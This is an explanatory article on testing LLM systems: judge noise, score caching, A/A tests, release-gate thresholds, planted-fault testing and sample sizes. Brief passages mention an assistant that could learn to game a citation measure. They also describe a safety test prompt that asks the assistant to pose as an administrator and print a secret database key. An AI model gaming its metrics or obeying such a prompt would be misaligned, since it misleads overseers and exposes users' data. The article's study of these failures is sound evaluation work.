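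Another reason to read outputs first is that people often don't know their own criteria until they see some. *Who Validates the Validators?*, by Shankar and colleagues, describes a study in which nine practitioners used EvalGen on a task that extracted well-known names from tweets. The participants' standards changed as they graded, which the researchers named *criteria drift*. Five of the nine wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. Two participants at first failed any answer that contained something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough for most of the items to be proper nouns. One participant twice failed an output that seemed acceptable, to stay consistent with earlier grades.

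A study of nine people working for up to 40 minutes, most of them on a task someone else had set, can't show how much criteria drift in a team that knows its product. Drift also isn't always an improvement. Relaxing "all" to "most" after seeing the system fail may be sensible, or it may just lower the standard. A team that does this while looking at a candidate it wants to ship can talk itself into approving it. A sensible compromise is to change criteria only between comparisons, and to score both the baseline and the candidate again under the new criteria.

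In practice the two sides take similar approaches. Anthropic also tells teams to start from real failures and to read transcripts, and its own experience shows why. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42 percent on a public benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then found faults in the test, including a grader that marked 96.12 wrong because the listed answer was 96.124991…. With the faults fixed and fewer constraints on how the model worked, the score was 95 percent. Anthropic also developed its coding agent, Claude Code, through quick changes based on feedback from employees and users before adding evals.

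Husain and Shankar accept that a team can write a test early when it knows exactly what success looks like, such as never mentioning competitors. Airbnb's method is closer to theirs than its name suggests, because Girme and colleagues want real errors to determine the metrics. They also want goals and release conditions set at the start. The two sides still disagree mostly about how to build a feature that doesn't exist yet. A team replacing a baseline already has outputs to read. It can write the test for a $100 refund limit straight away and read some conversations before it defines a good tone.

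### When the score moves by itself

Even good tests need steady scores, and Airbnb's weren't steady. Some of its evaluations compare an output with a *reference*, an LLM-generated example of a good answer. Saberidokht reports that about three-quarters of the references changed when Airbnb regenerated them from identical inputs. The judge's scores also moved by about 1 percent between runs on the same data, while real improvements raised them by only 1 to 3 percent.

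Suppose a candidate appears to gain two points. If the judge happened to be a point harsh on the baseline and a point generous to the candidate, there was no gain at all. If the references changed between the two runs, baseline and candidate were also marked against different answer keys. (Many of the new references may have meant the same as the old ones, since Saberidokht counts any difference in wording.)

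A total score can move by only 1 percent while many more of the individual outcomes change. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 prompts, then repeated the comparison with the same answers, instructions and model version, at temperature zero. The total score moved by about one point, but the outcome changed between a win, a tie and a loss on 21.2 percent of prompts. The 105 changes nearly cancelled out, with 56 favouring one model and 49 the other. Most of the instability was in close calls. Repeating the run changed 43 percent of the exact ties but only about 5 percent of the clearest outcomes.

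Some cases will count as lost or gained only because the judge changed its verdict. The sign test still works well enough. For a split of 56 to 49, it gives p = 0.56, which correctly suggests no real difference. A gate that blocked a candidate over any single lost case would be much less reliable.

Some AI judges change their verdicts across repeated runs much more often than others. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026) ran four judges ten times each at temperature zero. On one benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 0.13 percent of its verdicts and Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed between 5 and 10 percent. These are not the newest models, and a team can't use the results to predict the figure for its own judge without measuring it.

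Saberidokht thinks collecting more samples won't remove much of the noise in Airbnb's scores, which seems too pessimistic for random variation. In Ayyagari's main experiment, with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the judge, the set of top-ranked models was the same in all ten runs because the changes between runs mostly averaged out. But more samples don't help when a judge makes the same mistake every time.

### Ambiguous task or mistaken judge

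Saberidokht distinguishes two sources of uncertainty. *Aleatoric* uncertainty arises when the task itself is ambiguous and more than one answer or rating is defensible. *Epistemic* uncertainty arises when the judge lacks the knowledge, evidence or ability to rate the answer properly.

The tweet task was ambiguous. When a tweet included "#Nike", one participant didn't want Nike extracted, while another wanted the name without the hash symbol. EvalGen gave both the same check, which matched only one person's grades. A better model couldn't have satisfied both. Airbnb's faithfulness judge, by contrast, was wrong to fail accurate paraphrases, and a better rubric removed nearly half of its disagreements with the product manager.

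Scoring the same output several times shows which cases get inconsistent scores. Saberidokht gives one case with scores of 0.78, 0.80, 0.79, 0.81 and 0.78, and another with 0.45, 0.83, 0.52, 0.88 and 0.60. The second case needs attention, but the team can't tell the cause from the scores alone. The obvious next step is to ask experts to rate the output. If they agree on the right rating, the judge needs work. If they disagree too, the team has to rewrite the case or accept more than one rating.

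Forcing experts to choose a single rating can lead a team to choose the wrong judge. In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues compared five commercial models as judges of toxic comments. The judge chosen by the usual method, which reduces people's ratings to one correct label, performed 34 percent worse than the judge chosen when they allowed for several reasonable ratings. They recommend letting raters mark every rating they consider reasonable.

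### Storing the judgments

Airbnb considered asking the judge several times and taking the majority verdict. Saberidokht objects that this costs a lot at scale and moves the result towards the judge's usual opinion, which may be wrong. Airbnb chose instead to judge identical outputs only once. When its engineers examined their workload, they found that more than half of the outputs from different candidates were identical, character for character, and that the company had been paying to judge them again and adding noise each time.

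The solution was a *cache*, a store of earlier results. It indexes each reference by the test case and the settings used to generate it, and each score by the case, the exact output, the judge's configuration and the metric. If all of these match an earlier request, the system returns the stored result. Otherwise the judge scores the output and the system saves the score. The cache also lets a job that fails at case 8,000 resume there.

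Suppose the baseline and candidate give the same reply in 300 of 500 cases. If Airbnb's judge were as inconsistent as Yorke's, scoring every reply afresh would produce different scores for about 64 of those 300 pairs of identical replies. This number is only illustrative, because Yorke's judge compared pairs of answers and Airbnb's scores them singly. The cache gives identical replies the same score, which is correct because two identical replies to the same request can't differ in quality. The judge's noise can then affect only the 200 cases where the replies differ.

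### Smaller updates and tests of the whole path

Once evaluation was faster, training became the bottleneck. Airbnb adapts a model by training a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights added to a base model that stays fixed. The adapter's *rank* determines how much it can learn. Training an adapter with a rank of a few hundred for an 8-billion-parameter model takes days and can damage answers that were already good. A bug might therefore go unfixed for weeks, until the next release.

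Airbnb now fixes individual bugs with what it calls a *micro adapter*, which has a rank below 50, sits on top of the existing adapter without changing its weights, and trains in under an hour on a single graphics processor. A patch must not cause regressions in areas that experts have reviewed, and people check any outputs about which the system is highly uncertain. Airbnb then releases the patch gradually, with automatic rollback. The whole process, including evaluation, takes less than a day.

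Patches can interfere with one another, as can instructions added to a prompt. Airbnb combines patches that respond to overlapping inputs and removes those that go unused. When one category has too many patches, Airbnb retrains the model properly. In areas that no expert has reviewed, a patch could still do harm without failing the first check.

Airbnb's engineers also found that language detection, input preparation, the model and the servers could each work when tested separately but fail unexpectedly when combined. They now run a small set of inputs through the entire production path for every release candidate, measuring quality and the slowest response times. The set resembles real traffic, but with extra cases from less common languages and input types, and from past incidents. It is meant to catch faults such as a detector misreading a message that mixes two languages, or a preparation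 step cutting off a field the model needs.

Saberidokht reports that fixes that used to take weeks now take a day. There are no figures for how many regressions the new tests have caught, or for how far the 1 percent drift fell once the cache was in place. So there is good evidence that Airbnb can release changes faster, but weaker evidence that the changes are better.

### Repeatable and wrong

A cache makes a score repeatable but doesn't make it correct. If the judge wrongly fails a good answer, the cached answer fails in every comparison until the judge's configuration changes. Without a cache, the judge might pass the answer next time, and someone could notice the inconsistency. A wrong reference does even more harm, because the judge will mark down every candidate that gives the correct answer.

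A stored baseline score can also include random error. If the judge happened to score the baseline's replies too high, every later candidate with different replies starts at a disadvantage. Repeated runs would have averaged out this error.

The stored scores also don't show how much the judge's verdicts vary between runs. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), a judge scored 82 pairs twice, bypassing the cache the second time, and gave the same verdict on 71. With the cache on, all 82 verdicts would have matched.

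A naturally consistent judge can still be badly biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested whether judges favour an answer because of its position. They showed each pair of answers in both orders, so an unbiased judge should choose each position half the time. Qwen 3 8B had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, where 1 is perfect, yet its choices were 19 points away from an even split. Similarly, in Yorke's results, GPT-4.1 changed only 2 percent of outcomes on a repeat run under one set of instructions, but its outcomes differed from those under the default instructions on 47 percent of prompts, where at most one of the two outcomes can be right.

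Ren and Ahn found a more ordinary mistake in their own system. To save money, they had been sending their judge only the beginning and end of long answers, which for SharpInsight's longest reports came to about 6 percent of the text. Judged on these extracts, 18 of 20 reports seemed free of contradictions. When the judge was given the same reports in full, only one did. Storing the first set of scores would have kept them stable, but most of them were wrong.

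Airbnb has a partial defence. Saberidokht considers a difference meaningful only if it holds under another judge, and doesn't think a gain that fails this check is worth shipping, even if it is statistically significant. Scoring each new output several times and storing the average would also help, as would having people check a sample of stored judgments. Norman and colleagues recommend at least three repeat runs with caching off before a team relies on a judge. The stored configuration also needs to include the judge's exact model version. If it includes only a general name, the provider can replace the model behind that name, leaving the team with a mix of judgments from the old and new models.

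### Comparing a version with itself

An *A/A test* runs the usual comparison on two copies of the same version. Any difference in their scores is noise, and its size shows how large a difference between two versions has to be to be credible.

Arnob (2026), in *LLM regression testing*, ran a small test for the software company Verne. A Llama model answered the same 150 maths problems ten times at temperature 0.7, and its scores ranged from 81.3 to 86.0 percent. Treating any three-point gap as a regression would have raised a false alarm in 10 of the 45 pairs of runs. A paired test on the individual problems raised none. Code marked the answers, so all the noise came from the model being tested, and caching judgments would not remove it.

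Ren and Ahn ran a much larger test on SharpInsight's records of 8,537 requests from 1,136 users. They randomly split the users in half, compared the halves on seven measures such as failures and response time, and repeated this 4,000 times. Although both halves had used the same system, a standard test that treated every request as independent found at least one "significant" difference in 98 percent of the splits.

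Testing seven measures explains only part of that. If the measures and requests had been independent, about 28 percent of the splits would have produced a false alarm. The main cause was that requests from the same person tend to be similar, so a few heavy users who landed in the same half could shift its results. Commey's templates created the same problem on a smaller scale. Ren and Ahn switched to a test that groups requests by user, and used half of the splits to set a threshold for each measure. On the remaining splits, the false alarm rate fell to 4.5 percent.

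They then deliberately damaged the records of one half, for example by blanking out answers, to check what this quieter gate could still catch. To be detected 80 percent of the time, a fault had to raise the failure rate by 3.2 percentage points, almost doubling it from the normal 3.6 percent. Response times had to rise by 46 percent, and the share of users' messages that repeated an earlier request had to rise by 18 percentage points.

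The gate doesn't include LLM-judged answer quality, so these figures contain none of the judge noise that caused problems at Airbnb. A team that relies on judges has reason to run its A/A test twice, once with the cache on to measure how often the release gate would raise a false alarm in normal use, and once with it off to measure how much the judge's verdicts vary.

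## An automatic release gate over 38 builds

A team with steady scores still needs a rule for acting on them. Maiorano (2026), in *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate*, describes a gate that turned five scores into a release decision and sent only borderline results to people. The gate checked new versions of a marketing assistant in which eight agents split up jobs such as screening requests, doing research and writing the reply. The assistant ran on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and had no users outside the company yet. For four weeks, the gate ran every time a code change was merged into the main version, for a total of 38 runs over about 20 internal releases.

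### Five measures and one rule

On each run, a script put a bank of test questions to the new build and recorded the replies, the agents involved and the response times. The gate then calculated five measures:

| Measure | What it counts | Target | Rejection line | Range in 38 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task success | Cases completed with no recorded fault | At least 80% | Below 56% | 91.5–100% |
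| Context kept | Follow-up research questions where the assistant kept track of the conversation | At least 90% | Below 63% | 100% |
| Latency | Response time that only the slowest 5% of replies exceed | Under 15 s | Above 21.4 s | 8.0–14.6 s |
| Safety | Hostile or out-of-bounds requests handled properly | At least 95% | Below 66.5% | 96–100% |
| Evidence cited | Replies that cite a source, among questions that require a search | At least 80% | Below 56% | 50–100% |

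The gate promotes a build if all five measures meet their targets. It rejects the build if any measure falls below 70 percent of its target, and holds any other build for the engineers to decide. Maiorano calls a rejection a "rollback", although the build hasn't been released. Lower is better for latency, so the gate rejects a build if its latency is above the 15-second target divided by 0.7, or about 21.4 seconds.

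The paper's pseudocode treats every measure, including latency, as if higher were better, so it would reject a build with a latency below 10.5 seconds and hold any other below 15. Applied literally to the 38 runs, it would promote none, hold 28 and reject 10, including the nine fastest. The code for the safety score seems to have a similar inversion, since it counts a hostile request as a failure when the record shows that an agent blocked it. The published decisions follow the correct latency rule, so the latency error is probably only in the write-up, but a working gate could easily contain the same error. MLflow, an open-source tool for managing models, guards against it by rejecting any threshold unless the user declares whether higher is better.

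The pseudocode also gives a suite with no safety cases a safety score of 100 percent, and it treats context and evidence the same way. A team could therefore pass by deleting cases. *AGO AI Quality Gate* (Zeloni, Lo Conte and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate for document-answering systems that prevents this with a fourth outcome, "not evaluable". Missing evidence can lead to that outcome or to human review, but never to promotion.

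Their gate also blocks a release over a single critical failure, such as a leaked password. Under Maiorano's rule, a build can fail 5 percent of its safety cases and still ship, and one that fails a third of them is only held. Averaging seems wrong for cases like the test question that tells the assistant to act as a database administrator and print the secret key to the customer database. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026), a method for specifying and testing company agents, requires every safety case to pass in each of three to five trials.

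### Thirty-six promotions and two rejections

The gate promoted 36 of the 38 runs, held none and rejected the first two. Both rejected runs cited evidence for only 50 percent of the questions that required it, but met every other target. The third run scored 100 percent on this measure, and no later run scored below 86 percent.

Maiorano then tested what each measure contributed by removing some of them and applying the rule to the same 38 runs again, a procedure called *ablation*. The gate would have promoted every build if it had left out the evidence measure, or if it had used only task success and latency. Removing the safety measure changed no decisions.

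So only one measure distinguished builds tested on the same suite. Context was 100 percent in every run, and the safety score changed only when the questions did. The safety score had a single value for each size of test suite, such as 97 percent in all nine runs with 59 cases and 96 percent in all eight runs with 106.

The evidence measure is crude because it looks for a citation in the reply or a recorded source without checking that the source supports the claim. Commey's document suite has the same gap. Maiorano accepts that a system could learn to game the evidence measure.

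### Did the gate catch the bad builds?

Maiorano argues that the gate was effective because the full version promoted no severe failures, while the versions without the evidence measure promoted two. But the "severe failures" are the two runs that fell below the gate's own rejection line, so by definition the full gate could not have promoted them. The ablation shows that the evidence measure caused the rejections, but not whether the rejected builds were the ones that would have failed users.

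Maiorano also reports that no promoted build led to a rejection in a later run. This is weak support for the gate, because the same gate produced the later verdicts. Complaints or abandoned conversations would have been an independent check, but the assistant had no outside customers.

The thresholds were too loose to detect most losses. Task success averaged 97.9 percent, but Maiorano set the target at 80 percent to leave room for new features. On the suite of 133 cases, a fall from 97 to 82 percent would mean 24 failed cases instead of four, and the gate would still promote the build. The gate also treated two builds alike even though their latencies on the same 86 cases were 8.4 and 14.1 seconds.

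The only check from outside the gate was on individual replies. Maiorano took 60 test cases, 20 that the system had marked as fails and 40 that it had marked as passes. Without seeing those verdicts, two people and an LLM judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, decided whether each reply was acceptable. The counts below for the two people follow from the agreement rates and kappas in the paper.

| Rater | Rejected among the system's 20 failures | Rejected among its 40 passes | Kappa with the system |
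|---|---|---|---|
| First person | 6 (30%) | 6 (15%) | 0.17 |
| Second person | 2 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7 (35%) | 9 (23%) | 0.13 |

The second person rejected builds the system had failed exactly as often as builds it had passed, so the system's verdict did not help predict that person's decision. The first person rejected failed builds twice as often as passed ones, but still accepted 14 of the 20 that had failed.

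Maiorano argues that the gate and the raters detect different faults. Of the 20 failures, 16 were replies that took longer than 15 seconds, and the other four were errors in routing or in extracting the measurements. None of these faults is visible in the text of a reply. The argument is a good one for the slow replies, since users dislike waiting even for a well-written reply.

The reply is less reassuring about the 40 passes. The Gemini judge rejected nine of them for faults such as truncated text, invented product features and answers in the wrong language, and the two human raters rejected six and four. Maiorano credits the gate with exposing invented features, among other errors. If the gate and the raters do detect different faults, the gate was missing faults in content and also needed a content judge, calibrated in the way Airbnb describes. The human raters are an imperfect standard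 too, as the kappa between them was only 0.36.

### Minimum scores and limits on change

All five of Maiorano's targets are absolute thresholds, so the gate never compared a build with the one before it. A relative threshold, such as the retailer's five-point limit on losses, would have stopped the fall from 97 to 82 percent. The documentation for TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, calls the two kinds "value" and "change" thresholds and shows how to apply both to one measure.

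Relative thresholds can miss a slow decline. If each release may lose two points, task success can fall from 97 to 81 percent over eight releases while the gate approves every one. An absolute minimum of 80 percent would block a ninth such drop. Comparing each candidate with a fixed older release, as well as with the current one, would expose the decline sooner.

The right limit also depends on the purpose of the change. MLflow's change thresholds require a candidate to match or beat the baseline, by a margin if the team sets one. That suits a change meant to improve quality, but it would block a much cheaper model that scores half a point lower, which the team might accept. TensorFlow's thresholds can be negative, so a team can use them to allow a small drop in score.

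Relative thresholds also allow a more useful kind of hold. Zeloni and colleagues estimate the probability that a candidate's true pass rate is more than three points below the baseline's:

ρ = P(p_candidate < p_baseline − 0.03)

Their gate blocks the candidate if ρ is 0.8 or more, sends it to a person if ρ is between 0.5 and 0.8, and otherwise promotes it, provided no single case has triggered a block or a review. People therefore review candidates when the evidence of a regression is unclear. Maiorano's hold covers scores that are clearly below target but not disastrous. None of the 38 runs produced a hold, so there is no evidence of how well that part of the rule works.

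### Planting faults on purpose

A gate is hard to judge by its history, because nobody knows for certain which promoted builds were bad, and bad builds may be rare. A team can avoid both problems by planting faults in the system. It then knows the correct decision for each candidate, and it can produce as many bad candidates as it needs. It can also vary the size of a fault to find the smallest one the gate catches. Ren and Ahn did this by running each fault 300 times at each strength.

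The idea comes from *mutation testing* in ordinary software, where a tool makes small changes to a program and counts how many of them the tests detect. Bhardwaj (2026), in *AgentAssay*, adapts it to agents. The planted changes include dropping an instruction from the prompt, removing a tool, substituting an older model and cutting off part of the input. The resulting *mutation score* is

detected faults / (planted changes − changes with no effect)

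The subtraction excludes harmless changes, because a test suite shouldn't be penalized for not detecting them. For example, replacing "summarize" with "condense" in a prompt may leave the agent's behaviour exactly as it was. Deciding which changes are harmless is difficult, and a team that wrongly excludes a subtle fault will get a score that is too high.

Maiorano (2026), in *LLM Readiness Harness*, ran planted faults through a different gate, one that compares candidates with a baseline. GPT-4.1 had to sort support tickets into the right queue and obey rules such as never asking for a password. One planted fault removed key safety rules from the prompt, and the other skewed the choice of queue. The gate tested each on 60 customer-support tickets and 60 IT tickets. These are the changes from the baseline, in percentage points:

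| Tickets | Planted fault | Correct queue | Obeyed policy | Whole task succeeded | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer support | Safety rules removed | +7 | −97 | −27 | Rejected |
| Customer support | Skewed routing | +7 | −8 | +3 | Rejected |
| IT | Safety rules removed | +2 | −93 | −33 | Rejected |
| IT | Skewed routing | −1 | −2 | −3 | Rejected |

Removing the safety rules made routing slightly more accurate on both sets of tickets. A gate that checked only routing would have approved the resulting prompt even though every reply broke policy, which is good evidence for scoring policy separately.

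The rejections for skewed routing are less convincing. On the IT tickets, the fall in policy compliance is about one extra violation. A gate that rejects a candidate over one ticket in 60 might well reject an unchanged prompt too. The experiment didn't include an unchanged prompt, so a gate that rejected everything would also have scored four out of four. Maiorano describes policy as a hard requirement that no run may violate, but the baseline violated it on two of the customer-support tickets and four of the IT tickets.

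A full test therefore needs unchanged and improved candidates as well as damaged ones. Zeloni and colleagues simulated all three. When the candidate was worse, their gate still promoted it in 22 to 35 percent of trials, compared with 29 to 42 percent for a simpler gate.

Maiorano's ticket experiment also contains a regression that nobody planted. A revised prompt, with added policy reminders and a stricter output format, answered faster than the original. But over three samples of 200 tickets, policy violations rose from 16 to 66 for customer support and from 26 to 75 for IT. Each is a loss of about eight points, as large as the loss from the planted routing fault that the gate rejected on customer support. Maiorano discusses the revision mainly in terms of speed and routing accuracy. The model lists violations in its own output, so the reminders may have made it report more of them rather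 than commit more. A release gate should have held this prompt until someone determined which had happened.

Planted faults also have limits, because the people who choose them usually know what the tests cover. In *Layer-Isolated Evaluation*, Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026) disabled seven components of a food-ordering agent, one at a time. Their test suite calls no language model and has 238 cases in 23 slices, mostly one slice per component. For six of the faults, the overall pass rate fell by only 2 to 6 points, while the pass rate for the broken component's slice fell by 25 to 91 points. The seventh fault, in the step that matches a customer's words to the menu, lowered the pass rate in nine slices and cut the overall rate by 26 points.

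Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the large falls are partly built in, since they wrote each slice to test a particular component. The other slices' scores mostly held steady, which is more informative because it lets an engineer trace a fault to its source. When they restored two real bugs from the agent's past, no slice's score changed. In another real incident, the agent failed to place about half of the orders that customers had confirmed. The slice that should have caught this had no cases in it, and people found the fault by reading conversations. A good result on planted faults is therefore evidence about the kinds of fault a team thought to plant, and bugs from the system's own history make a harder test.

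### When the suite grows

Maiorano kept adding questions to the bank, drawing on employees' use of the assistant, reviews of builds that the gate held or rejected, and newly written attacks. Most employee questions are routine, so Maiorano kept the bank from becoming too easy by sorting it into four groups: ordinary requests, complex tasks with several steps, questions that could lead the assistant to make things up, and attacks. The main suite grew from 59 cases to 86, 88, 106 and finally 133. Each added case lengthened a run by about six seconds, and the largest suite took 13 minutes.

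*Agentic Behavior Engineering* sets out a stricter procedure. Experts remove private information from a failure and turn it into a case that anyone can reproduce. When the fix merges, the case joins the permanent suite and the suite gets a new version number. Readers need that number to interpret a score, because it identifies the questions that produced it.

In Maiorano's data, average task success fell from 99.8 percent on the 59-case suite to 97.8 percent on 86 cases and 96.5 percent on 106. Maiorano attributes the decline to harder questions, and the data mostly fit that explanation. Scores dropped each time the suite grew and then recovered, for instance rising from 93.4 to 99.1 percent over the eight runs with 106 cases.

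However, harder questions can't explain all the new failures. Run 20 failed one case out of 86, and run 21 failed four out of 88. If the larger suite was the old one plus two cases, the new cases account for two failures at most, so at least one case that passed in run 20 failed in run 21. That might be a regression or random variation.

Between runs 33 and 34, the test set grew from 106 to 133 cases, and the pass rate fell from 99.1 percent (105 passed) to 95.5 percent (127 passed). If all six failures in run 34 were among the 27 new cases, the later build may be as good as the earlier one, but if they were all among the old cases, it failed at least five that the earlier build passed. The overall score is the same either way, and the gate promoted the build.

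The solution is to run the earlier build on all 133 cases as well, then count lost and gained cases. The team can only do this if it can still run the earlier build with its prompt, model, documents and tools. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends keeping the baseline in working order for this reason, and rerunning at least a sample of its cases for each comparison. If the earlier build now fails cases it used to pass, something other than the candidate has changed, perhaps the judge or a server, and the team should stop the release until it knows what. When the suite changes, the same work recommends running the old and new suites side by side for a while, reporting results on the cases they share, and recording a new baseline for the revised suite.

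Absolute thresholds have the same problem, because a fixed target becomes harder or easier to meet as the questions change. In the runs with 59 cases, the median latency was 9.9 seconds. In the last five runs, on suites of 83 and 133 cases, every build took between 13.8 and 14.6 seconds. Adding a few complex questions could push the next build over the 15-second limit even if the assistant itself were no slower.

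New cases can also bias the comparison toward the candidate if the team collects them from the baseline's failures. The baseline then starts with a score of zero on all of them, so almost any candidate will look like an improvement. Rerunning the baseline corrects part of this, because it will pass some of the cases it had failed only by chance. The rest of the advantage is real but limited to questions the team chose because the baseline got them wrong. Scoring the new cases separately keeps gains on them from hiding losses on the old ones.

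## How many test cases a gate needs, and how often they can be reused

Maiorano's suite reached 133 cases because new questions kept arriving, and nobody had calculated how many the gate needed. *Continuous Integration of Machine Learning Models with ease.ml/ci* (Renggli, Karlaš and colleagues, 2019) describes a gate, ease.ml/ci, that calculates this number. The team writes down a release condition and how sure it wants to be of the result. The system then tells the team how many cases to supply, and raises an alarm when it has used them too often for the results to be reliable.

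### A release condition with a guarantee

Conditions in ease.ml/ci use three variables: *n*, the accuracy of the new model; *o*, the accuracy of the old one; and *d*, the share of predictions that differ between them. For example:

n − o > 0.02 +/- 0.01

This requires the new model's accuracy to exceed the old one's by more than two percentage points, and allows the measured difference to be wrong by up to one point. The team also sets δ, the probability that the gate gets the answer wrong despite this tolerance. Many teams add a limit such as d < 0.1 so that users don't see a large share of answers change at once.

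The tolerance makes some results inconclusive. If the measured gain is above three points, the true gain is almost certainly above two, and the model passes. If the measured gain is below one point, the model fails. Between one and three points, the test can't show whether the true gain is above two, so the team decides beforehand whether to reject the model, which avoids false passes, or accept it, which avoids false failures. Renggli and colleagues' users typically chose to reject such models when a product had to keep improving, and to accept them when the users only wanted to stop obviously broken models. Zeloni and colleagues' gate instead sends unclear results to a person.

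### One candidate, then 32

The calculation is easiest for a condition on one accuracy, such as "above 80 percent, within five points". It relies on *Hoeffding's inequality*, which limits how far an average of independent measurements is likely to be from the true value. If a team measures accuracy on N randomly chosen cases, the probability that the result exceeds the true accuracy by more than ε is at most e^(−2Nε²). Setting this equal to δ and solving for N gives

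N = ln(1/δ) / (2ε²)

With ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.0001, the requirement is 9.21/0.005, or 1,843 cases after rounding up. Tightening the tolerance from five points to one multiplies this by 25, to about 46,000. The accepted chance of error has much less effect, since raising it 500-fold, to 5 percent, only reduces the requirement to 600 cases.

Suppose the team wants to use the same cases for 32 candidates, about one a day for a month. If it chooses all 32 before testing any, the chance that at least one result is misleading is at most the sum of the 32 individual chances. To keep that total within δ, the team allows each candidate a chance of δ/32.

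The requirement grows further if the engineer sees each result before writing the next candidate. There are two possible second candidates, one for each result of the first test, and four possible third candidates. Over 32 rounds this adds up to 2³² − 1 possible candidates, or about 4.3 billion. The engineer will build only 32 of them, but nobody knows in advance which 32, so the guarantee has to cover them all.

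| How the team uses the cases | Error allowed per candidate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|
| One candidate | δ | 1,843 |
| 32 candidates fixed in advance | δ/32 | 2,536 |
| 32 candidates, each free to depend on earlier results | δ/2³² | 6,279 |

Dividing δ by billions multiplies the number of cases needed by only 3.4, because δ is inside a logarithm. Collecting a new set for every candidate would take about 81,000 cases in total.

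Reusing test cases does harm because each pass or fail result reveals something about those particular cases. Suppose ten new prompts are all exactly as good as the baseline, and each changes the result on 20 of 200 cases. By chance, the best of the ten will typically look about three percentage points better than the baseline. If the engineer keeps that prompt and builds the next one on it, later candidates inherit this chance advantage when the team tests them on the same cases.

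The figure of 6,279 assumes the engineer learns only pass or fail. Engineers who read the failed conversations, as Airbnb and Anthropic advise, learn far more, and the guarantee no longer covers the prompts they write afterwards. The figure also assumes that the cases are a random sample of real use. A suite built from complaints and attacks can show whether old faults have returned, but its pass rate doesn't estimate the pass rate in live traffic, however many cases it has.

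### Fewer labels when little changes

The condition on the difference between two models is much harder to test. The simple method measures each model's accuracy separately and allows half the tolerance for each. With a one-point tolerance and δ = 0.0001, it needs 267,385 cases for 32 fixed candidates and 641,684 if the engineer sees the results.

Renggli and colleagues reduce these numbers by relying on new versions usually changing little. Cases on which both models make the same prediction contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy. If at most 10 percent of predictions can change, that difference varies much less from sample to sample, and a tighter formula, Bennett's inequality, applies. The requirement then falls to about 29,000 cases for fixed candidates and 67,000 with feedback.

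People also need to label only the cases where the predictions differ, which software can find by comparing outputs. That leaves 2,188 labels for each new model.

The researchers tested the system on eight successive models that a team had entered in a competition to classify emotions in messages. The simple formula required 44,268 cases for a two-point tolerance, but the competition's 5,509 cases were enough because successive models differed on no more than 10 percent of predictions. The gate kept the seventh model and rejected the eighth, which fits how the models' accuracy changed on the test data.

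The saving is smaller for a system that writes text, because two versions of a support assistant may word nearly every reply differently, while two versions of a ticket sorter will often choose the same queue. Airbnb found that over half of its candidates' outputs were identical, so some applications will still benefit. Renggli and colleagues also assumed two seconds per label, which would let two to four engineers label 30,000 to 60,000 cases in a day, but judging a support conversation takes much longer.

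### Detecting a three-point drop

Few teams need one chance in 10,000 of error. A more usual standard is 5 percent significance and 80 percent *power*, which is the probability that a test detects a real difference of a given size. If each version runs on its own cases, the number needed per version is

N = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are the two pass rates. The constant is (1.96 + 0.84)², with 1.96 coming from the significance level and 0.84 from the power. Detecting a fall from 80 to 77 percent takes about 2,940 cases per version, or about 2,800 with the common shortcut of using the 80 percent rate for both terms in the brackets.

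Running both versions on the same cases is cheaper. If the result changes on a share *d* of the cases and the drop is Δ, then

N = 7.85 × (d − Δ²) / Δ²

If results change on 10 percent of cases, detecting a three-point drop takes about 860 cases. If they change on 20 percent, it takes about 1,740, because more of the changes are noise. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* found a similar benefit from pairing in 40 comparisons of language models, where it cut the number of cases needed by a median factor of 2.15. The paper also warns against adjusting the output of a sample-size calculator meant for unpaired tests. In its example, a common adjustment gives 515 cases when 1,028 are needed.

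The suites described so far mostly have between 30 and 200 cases. The next table shows what they can detect with the sign test if the candidate changes the result on 10 percent of cases:

| Cases in suite | Results that change | Mildest significant split | Net loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 3 | None | — |
| 60 | 6 | 6 lost, 0 gained | 10 points |
| 100 | 10 | 9 lost, 1 gained | 8 points |
| 200 | 20 | 15 lost, 5 gained | 5 points |
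| 500 | 50 | 33 lost, 17 gained | 3.2 points |

With 200 cases, a gate that blocks only significant losses would catch a true three-point drop about a quarter of the time. A drop would have to be about six points for the gate to catch it 80 percent of the time, and larger still if the candidate and baseline disagreed on more cases. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) compares two ways of answering questions about videos, whose results differed on 35 of 200 questions. At 80 percent power, that comparison could detect only differences of 8.3 points or more.

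A non-significant result from such a suite is therefore weak evidence that a candidate is safe. *Judging the Judges* (2026), which compares ways of correcting bias in LLM judges on 400 cases, says to read such results as "no evidence of effect" rather than as no effect. If 20 of 200 results change, 10 for the better and 10 for the worse, the measured difference is zero, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a loss of 4.4 percentage points to a gain of 4.4.

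A stricter gate could require evidence that the candidate is less than three points worse than the baseline. On 200 cases, it would reject this candidate, along with most others that are exactly as good as the baseline. With a small suite, any threshold that misses fewer moderate regressions also blocks more good changes.

Small suites are still good at finding collapses, such as the one Commey found in Qwen 2.5 with 30 document questions. One case is enough if the assistant pays a refund to the wrong person. A run without failures is weaker evidence, because rare failures are easy to miss. A team needs about 3,000 random cases without a failure to show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1 percent.

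Running the same cases repeatedly averages out an agent's randomness on those cases but provides no information about situations outside them. Bhardwaj estimates that detecting a ten-point drop in an agent's success on one scenario takes about 100 runs. For 50 scenarios that is 5,000 runs, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 each.

### Is reuse as harmful as the theory suggests?

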